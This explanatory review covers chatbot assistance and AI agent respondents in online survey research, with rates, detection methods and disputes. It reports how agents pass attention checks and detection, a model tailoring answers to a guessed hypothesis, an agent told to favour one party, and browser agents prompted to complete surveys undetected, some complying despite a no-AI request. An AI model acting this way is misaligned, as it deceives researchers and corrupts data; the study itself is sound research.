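Across the four versions that allowed pasting, the criteria flagged 46 people and cleared 153. Mechanical Turk accounted for 41 of the 46 flagged people, and Prolific for 145 of the 153 cleared, so comparing the two groups is almost the same as comparing the two platforms. Mechanical Turk participants were younger, averaging 36 years old compared with 44, and were much more likely to say they gave others advice about technology. Some of the differences below may therefore have nothing to do with chatbots.

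The best evidence that the criteria found real chatbot text comes from the answers to two questions. One asked, "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Sixteen of the 46 flagged people named a scientist or technologist, compared with only one of the other 153. Six of the 16 chose Alan Turing. The unflagged group preferred friends, relatives and performers such as Taylor Swift. The other question asked for the shape of a red ball. Flagged people mostly wrote "sphere" or "spherical" (80.4%), while most of the rest wrote "round" or "circle" (68.6%). The difference in platform between Prolific and Mechanical Turk seems unlikely to explain the choice of Turing by itself.

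Two researchers also read the answers and judged which ones a chatbot had written. The criteria had flagged 80% of the people the researchers suspected and cleared the other six, but had also flagged 11 people the researchers did not suspect. A rule based on frequent tab switching agreed with the criteria for 79.9% of participants, only slightly more than the 76.9% agreement that would have come from calling everyone human.

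Xu and Malkin closely analysed answers to one open question, which asked what drone operators should do with people's data. Flagged answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. But the flagged answers varied less as a group. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 would mean identical, pairs of flagged answers averaged 0.535 and pairs of other answers 0.347. Only 11.1% of flagged answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others, so a regulator who relied on the flagged answers would underestimate how much people care about deletion.

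The multiple-choice answers are harder to interpret. After reading a short explanation of data aggregation, participants were asked to pick the correct definition from four options. Only 67.4% of the flagged people got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others, yet Xu and Malkin found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered the question correctly. Most likely, many flagged people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves without paying attention. If about 36% of them had picked an option at random and the others had done as well as the unflagged group, the flagged group would have scored 67%.

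Flagged people also gave significantly different answers to six of the nine multiple-choice opinion and experience questions. They were more likely to say they had flown a drone or seen a delivery drone. They were more comfortable with a drone filming them in their bedroom and with companies combining records of their movements, and less supportive of strict rules on the data. Xu and Malkin caution that these answers could reflect a chatbot's preferences or indiscriminate clicking.

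The questionnaire's answer options give some reason to think that careless clicking, rather than chatbot use, explains the differences. Four of the six options on flying a drone amount to "yes", so random clicking would produce a "yes" two-thirds of the time. Two of the five options on being filmed in the bedroom express comfort, and only one of the four options on data rules makes special treatment compulsory. Random clicking makes unpopular answers more common, and all six differences are in the direction it would produce. Chatbot use remains possible, but these results aren't evidence that people used chatbots to choose their ratings.

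The method couldn't have determined whether workers used chatbots to choose ratings, because choosing a rating involves no pasting. If a worker reads a chatbot's suggestion in another window and clicks on that rating, the only recorded sign is a tab switch. Browser agents can avoid the pasting criteria even for written answers. In a separate trial by Xu and Malkin, one agent typed without producing a paste event.

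### When some of the answers come from a model

Xu and Malkin advise researchers to be more careful about small effects, since some chatbot use will always slip through. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a persuasive message raises support for a policy by 10 points among people who answer for themselves, and that chatbot-written answers don't respond to the message at all. If *c* is the share of chatbot answers in both groups, the measured effect is

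(1 − *c*) × 10 points.

At 10% chatbot use, the effect shrinks to 9 points. Since the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, the researcher needs about 23% more participants to detect it equally well, assuming the spread of the answers stays the same, which is a manageable increase. At 83.7%, the effect is 1.6 points and the researcher needs nearly 38 times as many participants.

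The convenient assumption that chatbots ignore the message may be wrong. The message could change a model's answers more than it changes people's, which would inflate the measured effect, and adding participants wouldn't correct that error.

### What workers say about their own use

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed participants on an online platform, and 34% reported using a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, the survey had about 800 participants, all from Prolific, and the researchers promised that admitting to AI use would not affect their eligibility for later studies.

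Zhang and colleagues asked about people's habits across surveys in general, while Xu and Malkin asked about the survey the person had just finished. This difference may explain why the result looks inconsistent with Xu and Malkin's finding that nobody on Prolific admitted using AI and that the criteria flagged only 8% in the ordinary version. According to Zulkey, about two-thirds of participants said they never used a model, about a quarter sometimes did, and fewer than 10% did so very frequently.

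The two studies could both be right if workers who use a chatbot do so in only some of their surveys. Suppose, with invented rates, that the 25% who sometimes use one do so in one survey out of ten, and that another 9% do so in every second survey. On average, 2.5% + 4.5% = 7% of a survey's respondents would then use a chatbot, even though 34% of the workers use one at least occasionally.

People may under-report AI use if admitting it could lose them work. Researchers can test this with a list question, whichives participants several statements and asks only how many are true of them. Half the participants, chosen at random, see one extra statement about using AI. If the average count is 2.1 without the extra statement and 2.4 with it, about 30% of people have used AI, and nobody has had to admit it individually. The method needs a large sample because the other statements add noise.

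In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues ran such a comparison on Prolific, asking 504 people directly and giving another 1,996 two lists each (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*). Their statement was about ever having used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, so it again measures lifetime use, including in studies that allowed AI.

Participants most often told Zhang and colleagues that they used a model because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also said they used one when the instructions were unclear. Those who never used one tended to say that it would be cheating or would harm the research. These answers suggest that some chatbot use has little to do with speed, and that clearer questions might reduce it. But participants also had an incentive to give the more respectable reasons.

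Interviews produced similar findings. Xu and Malkin report that Schirra, Volkov and Bentley interviewed 17 people who take part in online studies and found that they used chatbots to polish their answers rather than create them. Interviews with 17 volunteers can't show how common this is, and workers who paste in whole answers are probably less likely to agree to an interview about it.

Participants who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using chatbots. Zulkey notes that this could bias public opinion data, because groups that use chatbots more would have more of their answers rewritten in a chatbot's style.

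To test the effects of that style, Zhang and colleagues compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers written by language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. People wrote in more concrete and emotional terms, and used more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A survey full of model-written answers could therefore make prejudice look rarer than it is. Because the models wrote the whole answers, the comparison describes the most complete kind of chatbot use. Someone who drafts an angry answer and asks a chatbot for help with the grammar may lose much less of the anger.

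### What researchers notice

Of the 100 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed model-written answers. This is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with a rate of 8% or 34% of workers. Many of the other 56 probably received such answers without realising it, since even if only 2% of workers used a chatbot, a study with 100 participants would include at least one user 87% of the time. But some may have avoided them through good study design. Experience also seems to matter, as 60% of those with more than five years of crowdsourcing had noticed model-written answers.

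Most of the 44 relied on judgment. Of these signs, 28 cited an AI-like writing style, 19 cited overly fluent or generic answers, and 14 cited close similarity between workers' answers. Only five used automatic detectors, and nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Unusually fast completion was the other common sign, but in Xu and Malkin's data the flagged people took longer on the survey, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with about 6 for everyone else. That difference was not statistically significant and may partly reflect the platforms. Speed is still a fair sign of carelessness, but a chatbot user who switches between windows may be slow.

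Nearly all of the 44 had expected the problem. Of these, 31 had taken precautions and ten had not, and half of those ten said they didn't know what to do. The abstract's statement that "half were unsure what precautions to take" is easy to misread because it doesn't specify half of whom.

Twenty-five researchers excluded answers they suspected were written with a language model, 12 kept them with a label, and six left them in the data unmarked. Seventeen rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment. Those are serious penalties to impose because of a writing style. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, so an honest person with unusually polished prose could lose both the fee and access to later studies.

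## What workers' own ChatGPT histories show

Sehgal and colleagues read workers' chats, which are more direct evidence of chatbot use than the traces in submissions that classifiers, pasting rules and researchers' impressions rely on. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the chats by time to 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in 1.00% of the submissions, but 68.4% of the workers had used it this way at least once.

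### Matching chats to submissions

The histories came from a separate study in winter 2026. Its participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, had completed more than ten Prolific studies, and had used ChatGPT at least weekly and for at least a month. Of the 2,884 people who met the conditions on ChatGPT use, 767 completed the study and donated their chat history. In July and August 2026, Sehgal and colleagues invited those 767 to upload their Prolific records too. They received 425 uploads, and 408 workers had usable submissions.

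The second invitation did not say that recipients had been chosen because of their earlier donation. The consent form said only that a coded identifier might connect their responses to earlier research records. A university ethics board approved this wording, which gave workers little reason to withhold their records for fear of what a comparison would show. They had also already donated their chats.

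Prolific's records show when a worker started and finished each submission. The researchers kept only submissions that lasted two hours or less, because in longer ones the worker may have just left the page open. They also required each submission to fall between the worker's first and last visible ChatGPT messages. Otherwise, work done before someone had a ChatGPT account would have counted as work done without ChatGPT.

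Workers sent ChatGPT at least one message during 12,564 of the 712,930 submissions, or 1.76%. Some of those messages may not have been requests for answers, so 1.76% is the upper limit on the share of submissions for which these histories could show workers asking ChatGPT for answers.

### Labelling 46,691 exchanges

The 12,564 submissions contained 46,691 exchanges, each made up of one message from the worker and whatever ChatGPT replied before the next message. This was far too many for people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, label them. It received the study's title and publisher, the messages, and up to four earlier messages from the same conversation. For each exchange it judged:

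- whether the exchange concerned the study that the worker was doing at that moment;
- whether the worker had given ChatGPT something to answer, such as a pasted survey question;
- whether ChatGPT's reply contained material that could answer any part of what the study was asking;
- what kind of answer this was, and in what format.

A whole submission counted as assisted if even one exchange contained such material. Explaining a confusing question did not count, nor did correcting the grammar of an answer the worker had already written. Xu and Malkin did count polishing, so the 1.00% uses a narrower definition of assistance than their figures do.

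To check the labels, the study's lead author coded a random 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88 of them. Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 50%, so κ = (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76, which is good but not excellent on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If all 12 disagreements were model errors in the same direction, and the rest of the data had errors at the same rate, the true figure would be about 0.8% or 1.2% instead of 1.0%. Labelling errors therefore matter little for the main result, although a second human coder from outside the team would have made the check more convincing.

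### How 68% of workers can affect 1% of submissions

The 408 workers made an average of 1,747 submissions each, so even very rare use of ChatGPT will usually show up in a worker's record. A worker who consults ChatGPT on one submission in a thousand has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in 1,747.

The share of workers who ever had assistance therefore depends heavily on how long the researchers observe them, and it is a poor measure of data quality. A requester needs to know the share of submissions that were assisted. Only 13.5% of the workers had assistance on at least 2% of their submissions.

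Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in assistance over more than three years, which is surprising given how much chatbots improved in that time. Workers may have moved some of their use to other chatbots. Of the 408 workers, 76.5% said they used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no histories from those services. Assistance from chatbots in general could therefore have risen even if assistance from ChatGPT stayed flat.

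### The 21 workers behind most of the assistance

The 21 workers with the most assisted submissions, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64.1% of the 7,100 assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, compared with about 7 each for the other 387 workers.

The 21 heaviest users were busier than average, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Without them, the overall rate falls from 1.00% to 0.40%, which implies that they made about 12% of all submissions and, as a group, visibly used ChatGPT on about 5.5% of their own.

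This concentration is also why the 95% confidence interval is so wide, at 0.72–1.32%, despite over 700,000 submissions. If each submission were an independent draw, the interval would be about 0.97–1.02%. But a few more or fewer heavy users among the 408 would have changed the result noticeably.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs across a worker's studies instead of relying on checks of single responses. If 5.5% of a worker's submissions are assisted, a requester who sees only one will nearly always see an unassisted one. A platform that examines 20 has about a two-in-three chance that at least one is assisted, if the use is spread evenly. The platform would still have to recognise the assisted submission, and removing these workers in advance is harder than identifying them afterwards from their chats.

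### Opinions, ratings and puzzles

Among the assisted submissions, 55.1% involved a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation. Another category, knowledge, comprehension or reasoning, was involved in 52.2%, and creative work in 11.9%. The shares total more than 100% because one submission could include several kinds of help.

Workers got help with bounded responses in 52.6% of the assisted submissions and with free text in 57.5%. The pasting records in Xu and Malkin's survey could not show whether workers ask a chatbot which option to click, but these chats show that they do ask for help with bounded responses. This matters for any character screen made up of ratings. Prolific's optional detector for model-written answers covers only open-ended questions, so about half of the assisted submissions included help that it was not designed to detect.

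The researchers defined bounded responses broadly, to include dates, calculated results and the names of people or places as well as ratings and multiple-choice answers. The published shares therefore group a worker who asks ChatGPT to solve a number puzzle with one who asks how strongly to agree with a statement about honesty. The shares also don't show that a rating is as likely to involve ChatGPT as a written answer, since a typical survey may have dozens of ratings and only one or two text boxes.

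In 40% of the assisted submissions, workers had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the others, the time between the first and last messages was a median of 29% of the time spent on the study. Sehgal and colleagues take this to mean that workers consult ChatGPT about particular questions rather than handing it the whole study. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies and among workers who used ChatGPT more in general.

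### Paid even when the study banned AI

Requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest, so an approval-rate filter could hardly separate the two groups.

Some workers had used ChatGPT even though their study prohibited it. The labelling model flagged 73 assisted submissions where the chat or the study's title contained such a ban, and the researchers confirmed 61 of them by hand. A worker had withdrawn one of the 61, and requesters approved and paid for the other 60.

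Even with 60 approvals and no rejections, the true rejection rate could be as high as 6%. The researchers usually didn't know a study's AI policy, so the 61 cases can't show how often workers broke a rule. Approval also doesn't mean that a requester believed the answers or kept them. Researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues excluded suspicious answers far more often than they withheld payment. Still, a worker who breaks a ban on AI evidently has little reason to fear losing the fee.

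### A survey that hides individual answers

Workers report much less AI use than the chats show. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers without selecting them for AI use. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool for a study, and 11.31% said yes (95% confidence interval 8.73–14.29%).

The others answered list questions, reporting only how many statements were true. Each worker saw two lists of three harmless statements, for example, that their latest study had involved listening to audio or watching a video. One list, chosen at random, also included the statement about AI use.

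If a worker answers "two", nobody can tell whether the AI statement is one of the two that are true. A worker who counts all four reveals that the AI statement is true, and one who counts none reveals that it is false, though that answer is less embarrassing. The researchers gave each list one statement that most people would agree with, one that few would, and one in between, to make these counts uncommon. Only about 1% of workers counted four.

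For each list, the researchers subtracted the average count without the AI statement from the average count with it, then averaged the two differences to estimate the share of workers who have used AI. Differences of 0.15 and 0.13, for example, would give an estimate of 14%. Because each worker contributes to both comparisons, the estimate is more precise than one from a single list.

The estimate was 14.24% (9.73–18.70%). The gap of about 3 percentage points from the direct question was not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that workers hid their use when asked directly. But the experiment could easily have missed some hiding. Keeping the answers secret made the estimate less precise, so its interval was wider than the direct question's even with four times as many people.

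Both figures are hard to reconcile with the histories. In a follow-up with 500 of the surveyed workers, 63.4% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. Among the workers who donated their histories, 68.4% had used it on a study. If the same share of the weekly users had done so, they would make up about 43% of all workers, even if nobody else had used it on a study.

Forgetting probably explains part of the gap, and a list experiment doesn't prevent it. Most donors had used ChatGPT on at most a handful of their many hundreds of submissions, and someone who checked one fact two years ago may honestly answer no. The donors may also have been unusually heavy users. Labelling errors could affect the share of workers (68.4%) more than the rate per submission (1.00%), because one wrong label is enough to count a worker who never used ChatGPT as a user, so the 1.00% is more trustworthy.

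### Why the published rates differ

Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, looked for Prolific participants who had pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers. After checking each case by hand, they concluded that about 9% of the 928 participants had used AI or outsourced their answers in some other way, despite measures to deter this.

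Two further studies counted AI agents acting as respondents rather than people who get help from AI. They are *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) and a competing preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that much of the literature confuses the two, so the table marks the agent figures separately.

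| Source | Platform | Task | Unit counted | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summarising a medical abstract | Submissions, nearly all from different workers | Classifier | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, early July 2023 | Same | Submissions, one per worker | Classifier | 33–35% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, late July 2023, no restrictions | Same | Submissions, one per worker | Classifier; self-report; telltale signs | 27.6%; 15.8%; 10.9% |
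| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific | Open survey questions in general | Workers, ever | Self-report | 34% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, pilot study | One page with an open question | Participants in one study | Any copying or pasting | 45%, an upper bound |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Studies with written answers | Participants in three studies | Keystrokes, checked by hand | About 9% |
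| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | Privacy survey with open questions | Participants in one survey | Pasting and self-report | 8%; 2% in a longer version; 0% after a request |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Same | Participants in one survey | Pasting and self-report | 83.7% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, July 2026 | Any study | Workers, ever | Direct question; list experiment | 11.3%; 14.2% |
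| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, weekly ChatGPT users | Any study | Workers, ever | Chat histories | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, weekly ChatGPT users | Any study | Submissions | Chat histories | 1.00% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Ten platforms | Survey | Respondents flagged as agents | Automated check of the browser environment | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk; 1% or less elsewhere |
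| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Seven platforms | Survey | Participants who failed tests for agents | Detection tests | 6–41%, depending on platform |

The highest figure for assistance, 83.7%, comes from Mechanical Turk, where some people may have taken part through several accounts. The 45% from Prolific includes everyone who copied or pasted anything. When Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting in their main study, only 4.7% tried to copy or paste. They also added other checks against bots at the same time, so the paste block may not fully explain the drop.

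Differences between tasks explain much of the remaining variation in these rates. Chatbots are unusually well suited to summarising medical abstracts, and rates of use for that task were around 30%. The 2025 Prolific studies asked for shorter written answers and found rates of 2–9% in versions without Xu and Malkin's request. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, many of which presumably gave workers nothing worth pasting into a chatbot.

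A calculation with invented shares shows how the 8% and 1% figures could both be right. Suppose 7% of all submissions go to studies with substantial writing, and 8% of those submissions are assisted, compared with 0.47% of all others. The overall rate is then 0.56% + 0.44% = 1.00%, and a little over half of the assistance involves writing, much as in the chats.

But nobody knows whether 7% is realistic, because Prolific's records list a study's title and publisher but not its questions. If 30% of submissions included an open question, the chats would show free-text help in only about 2% of those submissions, and the disagreement with the keystroke studies would be real. Part of it could come from definitions, since Xu and Malkin counted polishing and both keystroke methods could detect the use of any chatbot, not only ChatGPT.

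It is also unclear why 34% of workers admitted using a model when Zhang and colleagues asked about open-ended questions, but only 11% did when Sehgal and colleagues asked about any study. The second question was broader and was asked later, so it should have produced the higher figure. Differences between the samples may partly explain the gap. Newer Prolific members were more likely to report AI use to Zhang and colleagues, and people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in the 2026 survey.

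The table leaves out some published rates because too little is known about them. Sehgal and colleagues cite a rate of 4.4% from the political scientists Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their survey questions, sampling or analysis. They also argue that the rate is probably too high, because Westwood and Frederick show no sign of having used standard measures against chatbots. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their complaint about the missing methods is fair.

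### How far the 1% could be off

The most obvious gap in the ChatGPT histories is that they leave out other chatbots. If the donors used Gemini, Claude and other chatbots as much as ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the true rate would be about 2%. Selecting weekly ChatGPT users, on the other hand, biases the estimate upward. If less frequent users never had chatbot help and did a similar amount of work, the rate for Prolific as a whole would be about 0.6%. These bounds are rough, but the average would come near 30% only if workers used other chatbots far more than this.

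The histories can't show what workers submitted. Some workers may have asked ChatGPT for an opinion and then ignored it, which would make the count too high. The denominator also includes studies that workers abandoned or were screened out of. Many of those probably ended before workers had anything to ask a chatbot, so the rate among completed studies may be somewhat higher.

Selection bias is harder to quantify. Sehgal and colleagues compared the 425 people who uploaded their Prolific records with the 342 who didn't, and found almost identical ChatGPT use, at about one conversation every four days. This suggests that the second donation introduced little bias. But nearly three-quarters of the eligible people had already dropped out before donating their chats. Workers who ran several accounts or used ChatGPT on most of their submissions would have been most likely to leave at that step,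 because their chats could reveal it.

The results also apply only to Prolific, which checks identities and attracts better workers than Mechanical Turk did. Mechanical Turk workers' chat histories might have looked very different, but a similar study of them would be hard to do now that the marketplace has closed.

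## Programs that complete surveys without a person

An AI agent respondent completes the whole task, while the workers in the ChatGPT histories mostly asked for help with particular questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that such a program's answers could pass nearly all the standard quality checks. The best measurements so far suggest that these programs are rare in real surveys on most platforms.

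### 300 invented people

Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that reads the survey page, uses a language model to choose the answers, and enters them. He used OpenAI's o4-mini for the main experiments and ran each one 300 times. For each run, the model received a new persona with an age, gender, race, education, income, home state and political party, drawn at random with probabilities based on census estimates. It also received about 500 words of general instructions and a record of its earlier answers.

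The program answered 20 attention checks from the research literature for each of the 300 personas, and failed 10 times out of 6,000. The 99.8% pass rate covers only these checks, not all 43,800 evaluations in the study. No persona claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. One question told people to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

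The answers also fitted the personas. Average monthly rent rose from $591 in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 in the highest. Personas aged 35 to 44 had two children on average and spent about four hours a week at their children's sports events. Those over 65 had three children and spent no time at them, because the model inferred that the children had grown up. The program's answers to personality questionnaires were just as coherent, which matters for any screening test that assesses character.

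Some of these patterns are too neat. For example, none of the personas under 30 owned a home, while 94.3% of those over 65 did. Someone might notice this by comparing several hundred responses, but not by reading them one at a time. Westwood did not compare the answers with those of a large human sample, and he does not claim that they match what real people would say.

To save time, Westwood generated the answers for the experiments directly from the model, without the part of the program that operates the survey page. He documented the full process separately, with an example on Qualtrics, a common survey tool. The experiments therefore did not test whether the program could open an account on a platform, get past its identity checks and keep earning money there. They are strong evidence that passing attention checks and giving coherent answers no longer show that a person took part. They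 did not measure how often programs complete surveys in practice, and Westwood says he does not believe such programs dominate online panels.

### Distorted experiments and polls

Even a small share of agents could matter if their answers all err in the same direction. Westwood repeated an experiment in which some respondents consider a military strike on a democracy and others consider one on a non-democracy. In an earlier study with people, 41% supported striking the democracy and 50% supported striking the non-democracy, a gap of 9 points. Among the program's personas, support was 23% and 57%, a gap of 34 points.

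If *c* is the share of agents in a sample, the measured gap would be

(1 − *c*) × 9 + *c* × 34 points.

If agents make up 1% of respondents, the gap grows from 9 to 9.25 points, which nobody would notice. At 16%, it grows to 13 points, and the researcher would report an effect nearly 50% larger than the real one. The distortion varies a lot between topics. In a second experiment, on welfare attitudes, the increase was only about 3 points.

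Westwood attributes the larger gap to the model inferring the researcher's hypothesis and answering to match. When he asked it afterwards about the study's purpose, it answered correctly in more than 84% of trials. But the model could identify the purpose without fitting its answers to it. It may instead exaggerate a difference in public opinion that it learned from its training data. Both explanations pose the same practical problem, although hiding the hypothesis would help only if Westwood's is right.

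Westwood also tested deliberate manipulation. When he instructed the program to favour one party, it gave that party's candidate nearly all its votes in a question about the 2028 presidential election, while still reporting the persona's own party accurately. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents.

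At a prevalence of 1%, a poll that size would include sixteen agents, but they would threaten its result only if they favoured the same candidate. People who use agents to collect survey fees have no obvious reason to coordinate their answers. A coordinated campaign would also need accounts on the panel, and the pollster would have to select them. Westwood thinks that polls recruiting from random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune.

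### The dispute over real contamination

In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (February 2026), Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues extended the warning to experiments that measure behaviour, such as reaction times. They suggested that one of their own datasets from Prolific might already contain responses from bots. Their evidence was statistical and included an unusual distribution of response times and the way each response time related to the ones before it.

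Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data, compared them with results from a similar offline task, and concluded that the concerns were unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), the original team accepted that their markers could not show that bots were present, but they kept their main warning and published videos of bots performing three typical behavioural tasks. Chetverikov had argued that building a bot for a particular task would cost more than it could earn. The team made their bots by prompting alone, which weakens that argument, but the videos are again evidence only of what bots can do. The dataset was the only evidence from this exchange that bots had taken part in a study, and the team no longer relies on it.

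Westwood and Samuel Frederick had published a reply to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, arguing that contamination was "real and substantial". The 4.4% rate comes from this reply. According to *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, they audited one platform for unusual typing speeds and pasting. Those signs also appear when a person pastes in a chatbot's answer, so the 4.4% is not a count of agents and could consist entirely of people who had help from a chatbot.

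Rothschild and colleagues submitted a response to the same journal, *PNAS*, three days after the letter by Van der Stigchel and colleagues appeared. The journal rejected it in May 2026, and they published it themselves. They separate agents from people who get help, and they also distinguish an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it a link from one that maintains its own account on a platform without human involvement. Westwood's program could at most complete a survey from a link. An agent with its own account would also need a credible history and would have to get past platforms' checks on devices and on behaviour across many studies.

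This distinction makes large numbers of fake workers seem much less likely, but it is less reassuring about real ones. Someone with a verified identity and years of genuine, approved submissions could give an agent the link to each new study. Westwood similarly notes that identity checks can confirm that a human starts a survey but not that the same human finishes it. Each dishonest worker could still run only about one agent, unless they had several accounts.

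Rothschild and colleagues also complain that nobody can check Westwood's central claims because he withheld his code. This is only partly fair, because Westwood's paper states that the code for generating and analysing the answers is public, and that he withheld the scripts that enter them into Qualtrics to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore check the pass rate on attention checks, but they would have to contact him or write their own scripts to test the program on a live survey page.

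### Looking for agents on real platforms

Gordon and colleagues tried to measure the prevalence of AI agents directly in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the April 2026 preprint that found 1% or less outside Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detector had first been tested on 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent made by Prolific each completed 25 surveys. According to Retraction Watch, the detector caught every agent and flagged none of the people.

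The detector made no errors in about 125 cases, but its false positive and false negative rates could each still be nearly 3%. It flagged under 1% of responses outside Mechanical Turk, so all of those could be false alarms. A more serious uncertainty is whether it detects agents unlike the five that Gordon and colleagues tested. If it misses one kind of agent completely, its results will show none of that kind even when some are present.

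The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that the team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon therefore concludes that the flagged responses probably came from simple scripted bots, which have existed for decades. If so, we can learn little about language models even from the 16% on Mechanical Turk.

Westwood declined an invitation to work on the study. He objects that Prolific has a commercial interest and hasn't given outside researchers access to the detector, so they cannot verify the figures. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has since used the debate to reassure customers. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) calls the concern understandable but questions whether the problem is already widespread.

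*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports a more independent check by university researchers. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that flagged many agents but few people. Some of the rejected tests wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people. These five caught all the commercial agents running on simple instructions and all six agents that outside experts had built without knowing what the tests were. The five tests also caught agents running on strengthened versions of Westwood's instructions whenever the agent worked alone.

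Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five tests. With that as the false positive rate and a true positive rate of 100%, the correction for classifier errors gives the last column here:

| Source | People | Failed the typing test | Failed any of five tests | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
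| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% |

These rates are far higher than Gordon and colleagues found, though the gap between Prolific and the in-person group is small enough that it could be due to chance. The most likely reason for the difference is that the tests also flag human respondents. The typing test flags some kinds of pasting, and participants at home can look up answers, unlike those who sat with a research assistant. In Xu and Malkin's survey, most Mechanical Turk participants failed the pasting criteria although there was no sign of any agents. The corrected rates are therefore better read as the share of respondents who behaved unlike a supervised person,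 an unknown number of whom were agents.

The researchers also asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, removing everyone who failed lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's. The researchers take this as a sign that agents can distort a survey's results. However, people who use chatbots for surveys presumably find it more acceptable, so if some of the excluded participants were people, removing them also removed honest opinions.

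Earlier alarms about bots also turned out to involve many careless people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman, who has studied bad online data for more than ten years, attributes it to humans. Gordon agrees, but told Retraction Watch that he would not confidently predict even the next couple of months.

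### Trials with Claude, Gemini and Perplexity

Anyone can now use a commercial browser agent, which operates web pages on a user's behalf, without building anything. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tried three of them on their drone survey. They gave each agent three different prompts: a bare request to fill out the survey, a request that included an opinion about technology, and a request to complete it without being detected. They ran every combination ten times on three versions of the survey, 270 runs in all. The table shows how many of the 30 runs in each cell ended in a completed survey:

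| Survey version | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| With a request not to use AI | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini refused every time, because the consent form indicated that the survey needed answers from people. With the bare request, Claude completed about half of the runs on the ordinary version and otherwise objected that surveys typically ask for personal opinions. The prompt about avoiding detection reduced completions of the ordinary version from five to three for Claude and from ten to two for Perplexity.

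The request not to use AI had an uncertain effect on human participants but stopped Claude completely. Perplexity still finished seven surveys, but each time it chose the option saying it could not promise to avoid AI. Disabling copying and pasting stopped only Perplexity, which enters text by pasting.

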